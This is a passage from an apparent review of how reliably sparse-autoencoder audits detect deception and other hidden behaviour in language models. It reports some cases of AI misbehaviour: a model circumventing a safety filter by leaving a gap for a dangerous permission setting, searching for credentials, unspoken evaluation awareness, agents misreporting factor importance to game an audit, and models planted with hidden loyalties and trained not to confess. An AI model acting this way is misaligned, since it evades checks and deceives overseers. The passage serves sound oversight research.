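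### Fixed-length lists

A top-ten list is only informative if repeating the analysis would give a similar list. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for lists of the most interpretable features, using autointerpretability scores. To score a feature, one language model describes it from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will fire. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the score.

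They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Then they repeated the scoring with a different random draw of examples from the same text and compared the two lists of top features, A and B, using the Jaccard index:

**J = (number of features in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)**

Two random lists of ten from a pool of 250 share 0.4 features on average, for a Jaccard index (J) of about 0.02. Identical lists have a J of 1. For three of the four scoring methods, the overlap between lists from different draws was close to chance or below it, for both top-ten and top-20 lists. An auditor who reported the ten most interpretable features would probably have reported almost entirely different ones after a new draw.

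The average score did not reveal this. Even when the researchers switched between four collections of text, a bigger change than drawing new examples, the average on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 for one scoring method. Averaging can explain the contrast. If each feature's score includes random noise from the choice of examples, averaging over 250 features makes that noise about 16 times smaller (the square root of 250), but each feature's rank depends on its own score, which keeps all its noise.

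Comparing the descriptions wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they remained similar even when the scores changed a lot. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on most rankings; with two of the scoring methods, top-ten lists for Apertus overlapped more than 40 times as much as expected by chance. The instability therefore came mainly from the choice of examples, not the wording. Van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between rankings from the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text, so specialised features can't fully explain why rankings changed with the source.

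These results apply most directly when an auditor selects or discards features by interpretability score. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked features by activation and attribution, and those rankings might be more stable. In the open-model replication, a quick check with three training runs per model gave fairly similar lists of 200 features. These results don't show that every ranking is unstable, but an auditor can't assume stability.

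A stable list can still miss the most important property of a response. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give an example in which a model answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. They ran an ordinary SAE on each token of the response, added up each feature's strength and listed the top 128. The list included features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for mistakes. The list from an SAE they had trained on activations averaged over whole responses included a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

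The researchers chose this example by hand because the contrast was clear, so it doesn't show how often such omissions occur. The label may also overstate what the feature detects, since a feature that fires on all such puzzles could get the same label if models usually get them wrong. The example does show that the method of combining tokens can determine which features make the list. Der and colleagues also tried ranking features by their highest strength and found that this captured the overall character of a response much less reliably than adding up the strengths. Taking the maximum is better suited to finding brief spikes in a known feature, as in the Mythos Preview audit, than to finding whatever characterises a whole response.

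### Labels from the strongest examples

Readers of an audit see features' labels rather than the features' directions. Auditors usually write a label after looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and they may then check the label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether such a check is enough by varying the steering strength and steering several features together.

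A feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on statements such as the model saying it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature up at a strength equal to about a third of the activation's typical length made the model write like a contemplative philosopher. At twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared, although the label suggests they would become more common. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature down replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice.

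The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result because the Gemma text stayed coherent by every measure, while only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common automatic checks, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed damage in some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A steered model can therefore pass these checks when it has partly broken down. A planned search through 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no others that changed the style and left the text intact, because the strengths that changed the style also damaged the text. It remains unclear how common such misleading labels are.

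Steering several features together revealed another effect that their labels didn't suggest. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three preserved the grammar of these texts but filled them with placeholder words. The combined change to the activation was larger than any single one, so the researchers compared it with equally large changes in random directions. A strict test found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions with the three features and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the damage. An auditor who relied on the labels and tested the features separately would have concluded that they had nothing to do with recipes.

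A similar problem appeared in Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview. In the case involving login credentials, Anthropic steered with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning it up made the model search for credentials less, because it more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Turning it down also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In other cases, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

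Anthropic suggests that some features represent both an action and the idea that the action is bad. The label of such a feature can correctly describe the action without showing whether the feature encourages it. If an auditor reports that a "strategic manipulation" feature fired during a suspicious act, the reader learns something about how the model represents the act, but the feature may have made the act less likely.

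### Average interpretability scores

Developers often support an SAE by reporting the average interpretability score of its features. Smith and colleagues argue that this average can mislead because it gives a feature that fires on every token the same weight as one that fires once in a million. They recommend also weighting each feature's score sᵢ by the share of tokens pᵢ on which it fires:

**weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ**

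One counterexample is an artificial SAE for N-dimensional activations. N of its features do nearly all of the reconstruction but mean nothing to a human reader. The rest fire on specific pairs of adjacent words, so they are easy to describe. If these word-pair features greatly outnumber the others, the unweighted average interpretability score is excellent, even though almost everything in a typical activation remains uninterpretable.

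Weighting features by how often they fire can greatly change the average score. Suppose that 4,000 unreadable features score 0 and fire on every token, while 96,000 word-pair features score 1 and each fire on one token in 100,000. The unweighted average is 0.96, while the weighted average is 0.96/4,000.96, or about 0.0002.

Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that features that fired more often tended to be less interpretable. Ordinary averages showed no clear pattern across SAEs, but weighted averages showed that interpretability fell in nearly every design as more features were active at once. Changing the training penalty removed most of the very frequent features and made reconstruction slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that the change may only have split those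 features into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret.

Weighting by frequency, however, can hide rare features that matter for safety. A feature that fires only when a model plans a deception might be active on one token in a million, so it would have almost no effect on the weighted score. The ordinary average gives it more weight, but still only 1/100,000 of the total in a dictionary of 100,000 features. The weighted score measures how much of a typical activation an auditor can interpret, while the ordinary average measures how much of the dictionary they can interpret. Both could be high even if the auditor couldn't interpret any of the features relevant to deception.

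### Good reconstruction as evidence of coverage

Anthropic trained its Sonnet 4.5 SAE on one version of the model and, to test whether it would work on others, checked that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable. This is a sensible test for large failures but a weak one for failures on rare concepts, which barely affect the average error.

A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the SAE has found the only possible set of features, or the right one. Delisle and Tan show this for the dominant direction that massive activations create. In a TopK SAE, one feature pointing along that direction can reconstruct it perfectly. So can two features that point away from it at equal angles on opposite sides. If v is the dominant direction, d₁ and d₂ are the two features' directions, all of length one, and θ is the angle between each feature and v, then

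**v = (d₁ + d₂) / (2 cos θ)**

At 60 degrees, each feature needs a strength of 1. Each then supplies half of v plus a sideways part of length 0.87, and the sideways parts cancel. Other angles work equally well with different strengths. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so if the limit leaves room for both features, training does not favor one solution over another.

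Different training runs therefore produce different features, and the features that differ can dominate a ranking. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much ablating each one damaged the model's predictions. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

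The two-feature example explains why these features rank so high. Ablating one feature removes half of v and also leaves the other feature's sideways part uncancelled. In four models, removing only the sideways part reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage, so the ranking had largely measured a side effect of how the SAE divided up the activation. An auditor could ablate such a feature, observe serious damage and report the feature as important, even though another SAE with the same reconstruction score wouldn't contain it.

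This non-uniqueness result covers the dominant direction in isolation, but in a whole activation, other components constrain which features will work. The problem also varies between models and SAE designs. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 features recurred. With an SAE that penalises total strength, at least 95 percent recurred in all eight models tested. This penalty favours one feature along v, which has a strength of 1, over two features each at 60 degrees to v, which have a total strength of 2.

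Delisle and Tan also fixed most of the problem in TopK SAEs by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. The share of the top 50 features that recurred rose to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models, but only 44 to 68 percent of features recurred across the whole dictionary. If an audit uses a single SAE and finds no feature for a certain kind of deception, another SAE with the same reconstruction score might have one.

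### Pruned attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how features influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method for language models in 2025. As Der and colleagues explain, each node is an active feature or a possible output, and each connection estimates how much one node's activity contributes to another. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the features leave out. Researchers use the balance between feature nodes and error nodes to judge how complete an explanation is.

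Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built such graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. They replaced the model's neuron blocks with transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input, and added the transcoders' errors back so that the overall result stayed the same. They also held the model's attention patterns fixed. Any feature's input score then becomes an exact sum:

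**score − constant = contributions of earlier features + contributions of errors + contributions of the model's input**

Each contribution is a strength multiplied by a slope, as in ordinary attribution. The full sum has far too many terms to read, so the researchers ignored contributions below a threshold and traced at most 1,000 features further back. A typical graph still had about 10,000 nodes, because each feature had a separate node at every position in the image or prompt. Combining each feature's nodes across positions left between 900 and 1,000.

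Next they ranked the feature nodes by their total influence on the target through all connecting paths and kept the smallest set that accounted for 80 percent of that influence. They did this separately for the image and text parts of the model. They then dropped the weakest connections, keeping 98 percent of the remaining influence. This left about 400 nodes and a tenth of the connections.

The missing 20 percent of influence could reverse an audit's conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose influence measures the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. The nodes an auditor keeps contribute +42 and −38 to a model's choice between refusing and complying, for a total size of 80 and a net effect of +4. The dropped nodes make many small negative contributions that add up to −20. The full graph's net effect is therefore −16, so the pruned graph has the wrong sign even though it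 retains 80 percent of the influence.

Pruning did much less damage than this in FLUX.1, where it raised the average relative error of the sums by about 4 percentage points. Mazur and colleagues also tested their explanations by changing the features in a graph and having people judge the resulting images without knowing which had been altered. In several cases, features chosen from the graph could correct or change an image in ways that steering one feature couldn't. The pruned graphs kept enough information to be useful, although none of the tests concerned a safety decision.

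Mazur and colleagues left the error nodes unpruned, so a reader can see how much of the result the features don't explain. Removing those nodes would have made the graph look more complete than it was. But an error node combines everything the transcoder missed at a given layer, so the graph can't show what was missed. The researchers point out that summing a feature's contributions over positions can also hide information. A feature that contributes +5 in one part of an image and −5 in another sums to zero and may disappear from the graph.

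Researchers also choose which cases to graph. Mazur and colleagues examined about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, looking at 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test. They made this choice before seeing the test results, so the results couldn't affect it, but the published cases still come from the graphs that were easiest to understand.

This selection can exclude most failures that come from ordinary use. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a related method to explain why small language models failed at coding, mathematics, following instructions and multi-step tasks. For each failure, they needed one wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. Only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each test qualified, about 196 of 926 in total. The graphs therefore can't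 explain failures that build up gradually or have no single turning point, which could easily include deceptive plans.

### Turning activations into text

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind speaker describes a shift towards methods that researchers can test on current safety problems and names the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an influential example. Anthropic has since supplemented the feature lists in its audits with tools that translate activations into text.

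Anthropic calls one version of this approach a natural language autoencoder and describes it as training Claude to turn its internal activity into readable text. The Mythos Preview audit used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model that Anthropic trained to take the activation at a single token and write a short summary of its content. In principle, such a summary could avoid several problems with feature lists, because it can describe a combination of concepts and doesn't need a fixed dictionary or labeled features.

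A few phrases can't reproduce thousands of numbers, so the tool has to leave some information out, and its training determines which information it keeps. The word "autoencoder" suggests that training rewards text from which another model can rebuild the activation. If so, training may favour whatever accounts for most of the activation's length, as SAE training does. In the invented example, the twenty weak features made up only 3 percent of the squared strength but determined whether the probe detected deception. A summary could therefore describe the topic of that conversation accurately without mentioning the deception.

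The summary can also contain things that aren't in the activation. Anthropic warns that its tool may invent details, such as specifics of the conversation. Fluent text makes this hard to notice, and unlike an SAE's reconstruction, the text has no error term to show how much is missing.

An auditor's choice of tool can affect what they conclude, as one case from the Mythos Preview audit shows. After a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while it wrote this plan, but the text tool had described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers the two results compatible, because the features may show that the model was getting round a check without showing that it thought this was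 wrong. An auditor who read only the text might have missed the secrecy features, while reading only the feature labels might have led them to assume that the model knew it was misbehaving.

The tool's results also depend on where auditors apply it and how they count. To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic translated the activation at the colon just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming response. In simulated test conversations, 7.6 percent of turns showed awareness, usually without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. About 29 percent of whole conversations contained some unspoken awareness. So did a majority of complete investigations, which can include several conversations, partly because some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test. Anthropic gives all three results, but a report that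 gave only the per-turn result would make awareness seem much rarer.

A second method, a probe, agreed only weakly with these judgements. Anthropic built the probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test, and found it somewhat noisy. The four examples in the system card are all cases that both methods flagged. This makes each example more credible, but readers learn little about the cases where the methods disagreed.

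Anthropic treats a concept that appears consistently in the tool's output, especially at several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it. A concept that never appears in the output may be absent from the activations, but the tool may also have left it out of the summary, or the model may have represented it at a token that nobody translated.

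## What would an audit have to report to show that little was lost?

Auditors have mostly published short lists of features with little information about the rest of the dictionary. A few extra measurements would make these lists much easier to judge. Each measurement exposes a particular kind of loss, but it takes extra resources and can't show everything.

### Effect curves

Suppose an auditor has ranked the features and can measure a behaviour, for example by the margin between refusing and complying. A remove-only curve plots how much of the margin disappears when the auditor ablates the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 features, which shows whether those features are necessary for the behaviour. A keep-only curve plots how much of the margin remains when the auditor ablates everything except those features, which shows whether they are sufficient.

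Three invented models with two features each show why an auditor needs both.

| How the model uses the features | Margin lost by removing one | Margin left by keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up equally | 50% | 50% |
| Either one is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Both are needed | 100% | 0% |

A remove-only test would make each feature look irrelevant in the second model, and a keep-only test would do the same in the third. For the twenty weak features in the earlier example, both curves would rise 5 percentage points per feature, so a reader would see that a list of three covers only 15 percent of the signal.

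Diera and Scherp found that the word relation "is a more general term than" was easier to add than to remove, which resembles the second model. The opposite relation was easy to add and to remove. Their tests measured a probe's output rather than the language model's, so they don't show what the language model relies on.

The audit should also compare each curve with random sets of features, but matching the number of features isn't always enough to make the comparison fair. In an SAE that activates 100 of 131,072 features at a token, a random set of 16 contains an active feature only about once in 80 draws, so ablating it usually changes nothing. Random sets should therefore also match the ranked set in how often their features fire or in how much the edit changes the activation.

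With ten list lengths, two curves and 20 random sets for each point, an auditor needs 420 runs per prompt, or 210,000 for 500 prompts. That is practical if the behaviour shows in a single next-token score, but much less so if each run requires generating and grading a full answer. The far end of the curves is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues found that most responses became incoherent after they removed 3,200 features, and keeping only a few features puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

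Results from tests that only remove features also depend on the SAE's encoder cutoff. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares TopK SAEs of the same dictionary size on Gemma-2-2B. Removing a feature lowered the output score by an average of 0.152 when the SAE kept 25 features per token, but by only 0.036 when it kept 100. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend. A small removal effect can therefore mean that the SAE spreads the same effect across more features. Auditors could also report the top-k margin that Huang and colleagues defined, which takes almost no extra computation because the encoder already produces the scores.

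### The error and the interactions

If the auditor leaves out the reconstruction error, the keep-only curve may not reach 100 percent even with every feature included. A more direct check splits a known probe's margin between the features and the error, as in the reward-hacking case, where the features accounted for only 26 percent. This takes one run per example and a few dot products, which is less compute than any other check here. Auditors should report how much each part changes between honest and deceptive examples, because a constant offset can inflate either share. The split describes one probe and doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

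Comparing single-feature with pairwise predictions, as Ma and colleagues did, reveals interactions between features. For each prompt they ran the model on 384 combinations of 16 features, using 256 to fit the effects and 128 to test the predictions. A pairwise model has 137 coefficients for 16 features, but 320,401 for the 800 refusal features that Luo and colleagues found.

If single-feature effects leave 5 percent of the variation unexplained, the best additive model will still put some pairs of feature combinations in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues prove that these pairs contribute at most 5 percent of the total squared difference between combinations, so the mistakes are few or mostly concern near ties. But their test holds the unexplained error and all unselected features fixed, so it can't detect information lost in either.

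### A fixed minimum of checking

To find out whether a ranking is wrong, an auditor has to test some of the features it puts near the bottom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied a similar problem with models' explanations of their own answers. The study concerns factors stated in a question, such as a person's age or a number in a maths problem, rather than SAE features.

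The model answers a question and gives each factor an importance between 0 and 1. A checker with a limited budget replaces some factors one at a time and sees how often the answer changes. The model loses points for the squared gap between its report and the measured effect. If the checker concentrates on factors that the model reports as important, the chance of checking factor j is

**k × pⱼ / Σp**

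where k is the number of checks and pⱼ is the reported importance. A factor reported as zero is never checked and costs the model nothing. An honest report of a factor with an intermediate effect does cost something on average, because a handful of replacements gives only a noisy estimate of that effect.

Zhang and colleagues computed the best strategy for a simulated agent that cared only about its score. It reported 36.9 percent of factors as zero when they weren't. A bonus for each reported factor made the agent exaggerate irrelevant ones instead. The remedy was to spend a fixed share α of the same budget evenly over all m factors:

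**α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ / Σp**

With α at 10 percent, about 98 percent of the agent's reports were truthful, and the total number of checks stayed the same. Real models followed these incentives closely when shown the expected reward for each option, but much less closely when told only the checking rule. The result is therefore better evidence about how to design an audit than about how current models behave.

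In one of their cases, a question described Helen failing the maths part of an interview and John doing well, then asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the importance of gender as zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered that factor. This may not be evidence of bias, because swapping the two people would also change the correct answer. Either way, the model's report was wrong about what the answer depended on, and a checker who relied on it would not have tested gender.

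The argument about incentives doesn't apply directly to SAE features, because a ranking has no score to maximise. It could apply if developers trained a model against the audit. Either way, auditors who never test low-ranked features can't discover that some of them matter.

Random checks of low-ranked features rule out widespread problems more easily than rare ones. Testing 100 of these features at random has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that matters if 1 percent of them do, but only a 1 percent chance if one in 10,000 does. After 300 tests with no effect, an auditor could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 percent matter, which could still be 10,000 features in a dictionary of a million. Ablating large random groups would cover more features per test and might detect effects too small to see one at a time, but opposing effects within a group could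 cancel.

### A certificate for average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's approach requires no ranking. They use an SAE to derive an upper limit on the original model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the limit is low enough, they treat the SAE as preserving enough of the model's predictive behaviour.

They first run the SAE on calibration text and record every feature that it selects at least once. These features form a pool. They then build a proxy, which is the same model with one layer's activation replaced by a reconstruction that can use only features from the pool. On new text, they measure three quantities and combine them:

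**model's loss ≤ proxy's loss + ε + Δη**

Here ε is the average absolute change in loss when the ordinary SAE reconstruction replaces the activation, η is the share of inputs on which the SAE would select a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on any input. Every prediction is mixed half and half with uniform guessing to keep Δ finite.

The inequality follows from two bounds. First, the model's average loss is at most ε higher than that of the ordinary reconstruction. Second, restricting the features to the pool changes nothing on inputs where the pool contains all the selected features, and changes the loss by at most Δ on the remaining share η of inputs.

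The table has one column for an invented model with a vocabulary of 1,023 tokens, which makes Δ exactly 10 bits, and one for the measured values from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. Both columns allow for sampling error, based on 10,000 test passages and 95 percent confidence.

| Bits per token | Invented model | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's loss | 4.000 | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap, ε | 0.600 | 0.915 |
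| Inputs outside the pool, Δη | 10 × 0.01 = 0.100 | 16.97 × 0.0029 = 0.049 |
| Sampling allowance | 0.441 | 0.748 |
| **Upper limit on the model's loss** | **5.14** | **7.92** |
| Loss from uniform guessing | 10.00 | 16.97 |

An auditor could measure Llama's loss directly, and it was about 5.3 bits. The certificate is useful because it fails when the SAE distorts the model's predictions too much. It failed at layers 4 to 16, where its limit on the loss stayed above the loss from uniform guessing however much test text Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed for.

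Beating uniform guessing is a low standard, however. Layer 20 met it when tested on enough text, although the model running on the SAE's reconstruction had the same top next-token prediction as the original only 36 percent of the time. Even at layer 30, the figure was only 67 percent.

A limit on average loss can also hold when the SAE has lost a rare but decisive distinction. Suppose the invented model decides whether to lie at one token in 10,000, and the reconstruction erases the information behind that decision, adding 8 bits of loss at each such token. The proxy's loss and ε each rise by at most 0.0008 bits, so the upper limit rises only from 5.141 to 5.142, even though the proxy may get every one of these decisions wrong.

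The Llama measurements show how little rare features can affect the average. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text. The SAE would have selected at least one of these features in 89 percent of the test passages, but the proxy's loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The upper limit rose to 22.9 bits, because the formula applies the worst case to every input outside the pool. An auditor concerned about rare features should therefore report η separately. However, η can't reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks, because no input can select a feature that doesn't exist.

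A good certificate also doesn't mean that another SAE would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data for three language models. Reproducibility (how well features matched one to one between SAEs) kept improving substantially with more data, but at a different rate from reconstruction and similar scores. An auditor therefore can't infer reproducibility from a good score and has to train a second SAE to measure it.

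### How an auditor's choices changed an explanation

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined how much an explanation depends on choices that reports often leave out. It used language models trained on simulated workplace logs to flag employees who might be misusing their access. A day's score measured how badly the model predicted that day's log, and the explanation was a set of five SAE features that were more active on days of misuse than in a comparison group.

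The choice of comparison group changed much of the list. In one dataset, the original five features fired on 14 of the 73 misuse days that weren't used to select them, and those 14 days came from only two of the five offenders. Giving each employee equal weight produced features that fired on 39 days across all five offenders. But one employee still accounted for 78 to 94 percent of the difference in activity used to select those features, so a feature chosen this way may describe a particular person rather than misuse.

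In a larger dataset, removing the five listed features made the model's predictions slightly worse on days of misuse, by 0.0044 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But compared with removing other active features, the effect was no greater on days of misuse than on matched normal days, so the model used the features, but not specifically to recognise misuse.

Angdembay then tested how much the result depended on the control. The control was the edit most similar to the removal that left the listed features' readings unchanged. "Most similar" requires a metric, meaning a rule for how much a change in each number of the activation counts. One standard metric counts every number equally, while another counts each relative to its typical size. The tipping radius estimates how far the metric must move before the difference between removal and control disappears:

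**r* = 2|θ| / Σ|cᵢ|**

Here θ is the difference in effect between removal and control, and cᵢ is how fast θ changes with the logarithm of the weight on number i. A small r* means a slight change in the metric could reverse the conclusion.

The tests covered 34 runs on seven language models, including public models reading web text and real security logs. In 33 runs, r* was at most 18 percent of the distance between the two standard metrics. Moving that far in the worst direction removed at least 58 percent of the difference or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually had little effect. An auditor is therefore unlikely to erase the difference by accident, but could do so by searching for a suitable metric after seeing the results. The radius r* is an approximation rather than a guarantee. The edits also preserved the reconstruction error, so they couldn't test anything it contains.

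Some cases had no testable explanation. For one detector, Angdembay could build suitable controls for only 3 of 600 cases. A report that described only those three would not explain how the other 597 worked.

Angdembay recommends that auditors disclose:

- which parts of the record the score counts;
- the comparison group, and whether one person supplies most of a feature's apparent importance;
- how they built the control, with its metric fixed before they see the results, and the tipping radius;
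- which cases they couldn't explain.

These are proposals based on the measurements. The study didn't test whether the disclosures would help analysts make better decisions.

### When there is no known example

Most of these checks require an outcome that the auditor already knows how to measure. Effect curves need a behaviour to plot, and splitting a margin needs a probe trained on labelled examples. Testing low-ranked features at random still requires deciding what counts as an effect. The certificate needs only ordinary text, but it averages over that text, so it can miss rare decisions. An auditor looking for a problem that nobody has described can't use any of these checks to show that the features contain it.

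Researchers can partly answer this question by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and checking whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalty, using four combinations of training methods. This gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which they also trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

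With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals. An SAE tool that showed the top 50 features at each token for 50 generic prompts gave little benefit on any type of model.

This result doesn't show that the SAE lacked the relevant information. The generic prompts may not have triggered the behaviour, and the tool discarded tokens whose top features had no common theme, which could have removed relevant ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools. Repeating the test with 10, 50 and 500 features per token would help show how much the report cutoff matters.

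Such tests also need to separate what a tool adds from what an auditor could learn by questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) gives models a known decision rule. It limits the number of questions because an auditor who can ask as many as they like can often get the hidden information directly.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the tool used to look for it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched different versions on how often they showed the quirk. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1 percent of tests on models trained directly, but in only 16.3 percent on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The paper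 left SAEs out of its main comparison because they gave so little valid signal.

Planting can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that none of eleven earlier projects had fully reported whether their models could still chat normally. Across 19 of the quirk models, those that kept more general knowledge were easier to read (a correlation of 0.76) with the logit lens, a method that translates activations into likely words. Damage could therefore make a tool look worse than it would on a normal model. Narrow training can have the opposite effect, because it can leave obvious traces that make the tool look better.

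Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, with the planted behaviour equally strong in all of them. This would give auditors a more realistic estimate of how often they miss such behaviours. But according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours also works on ones that arise naturally.
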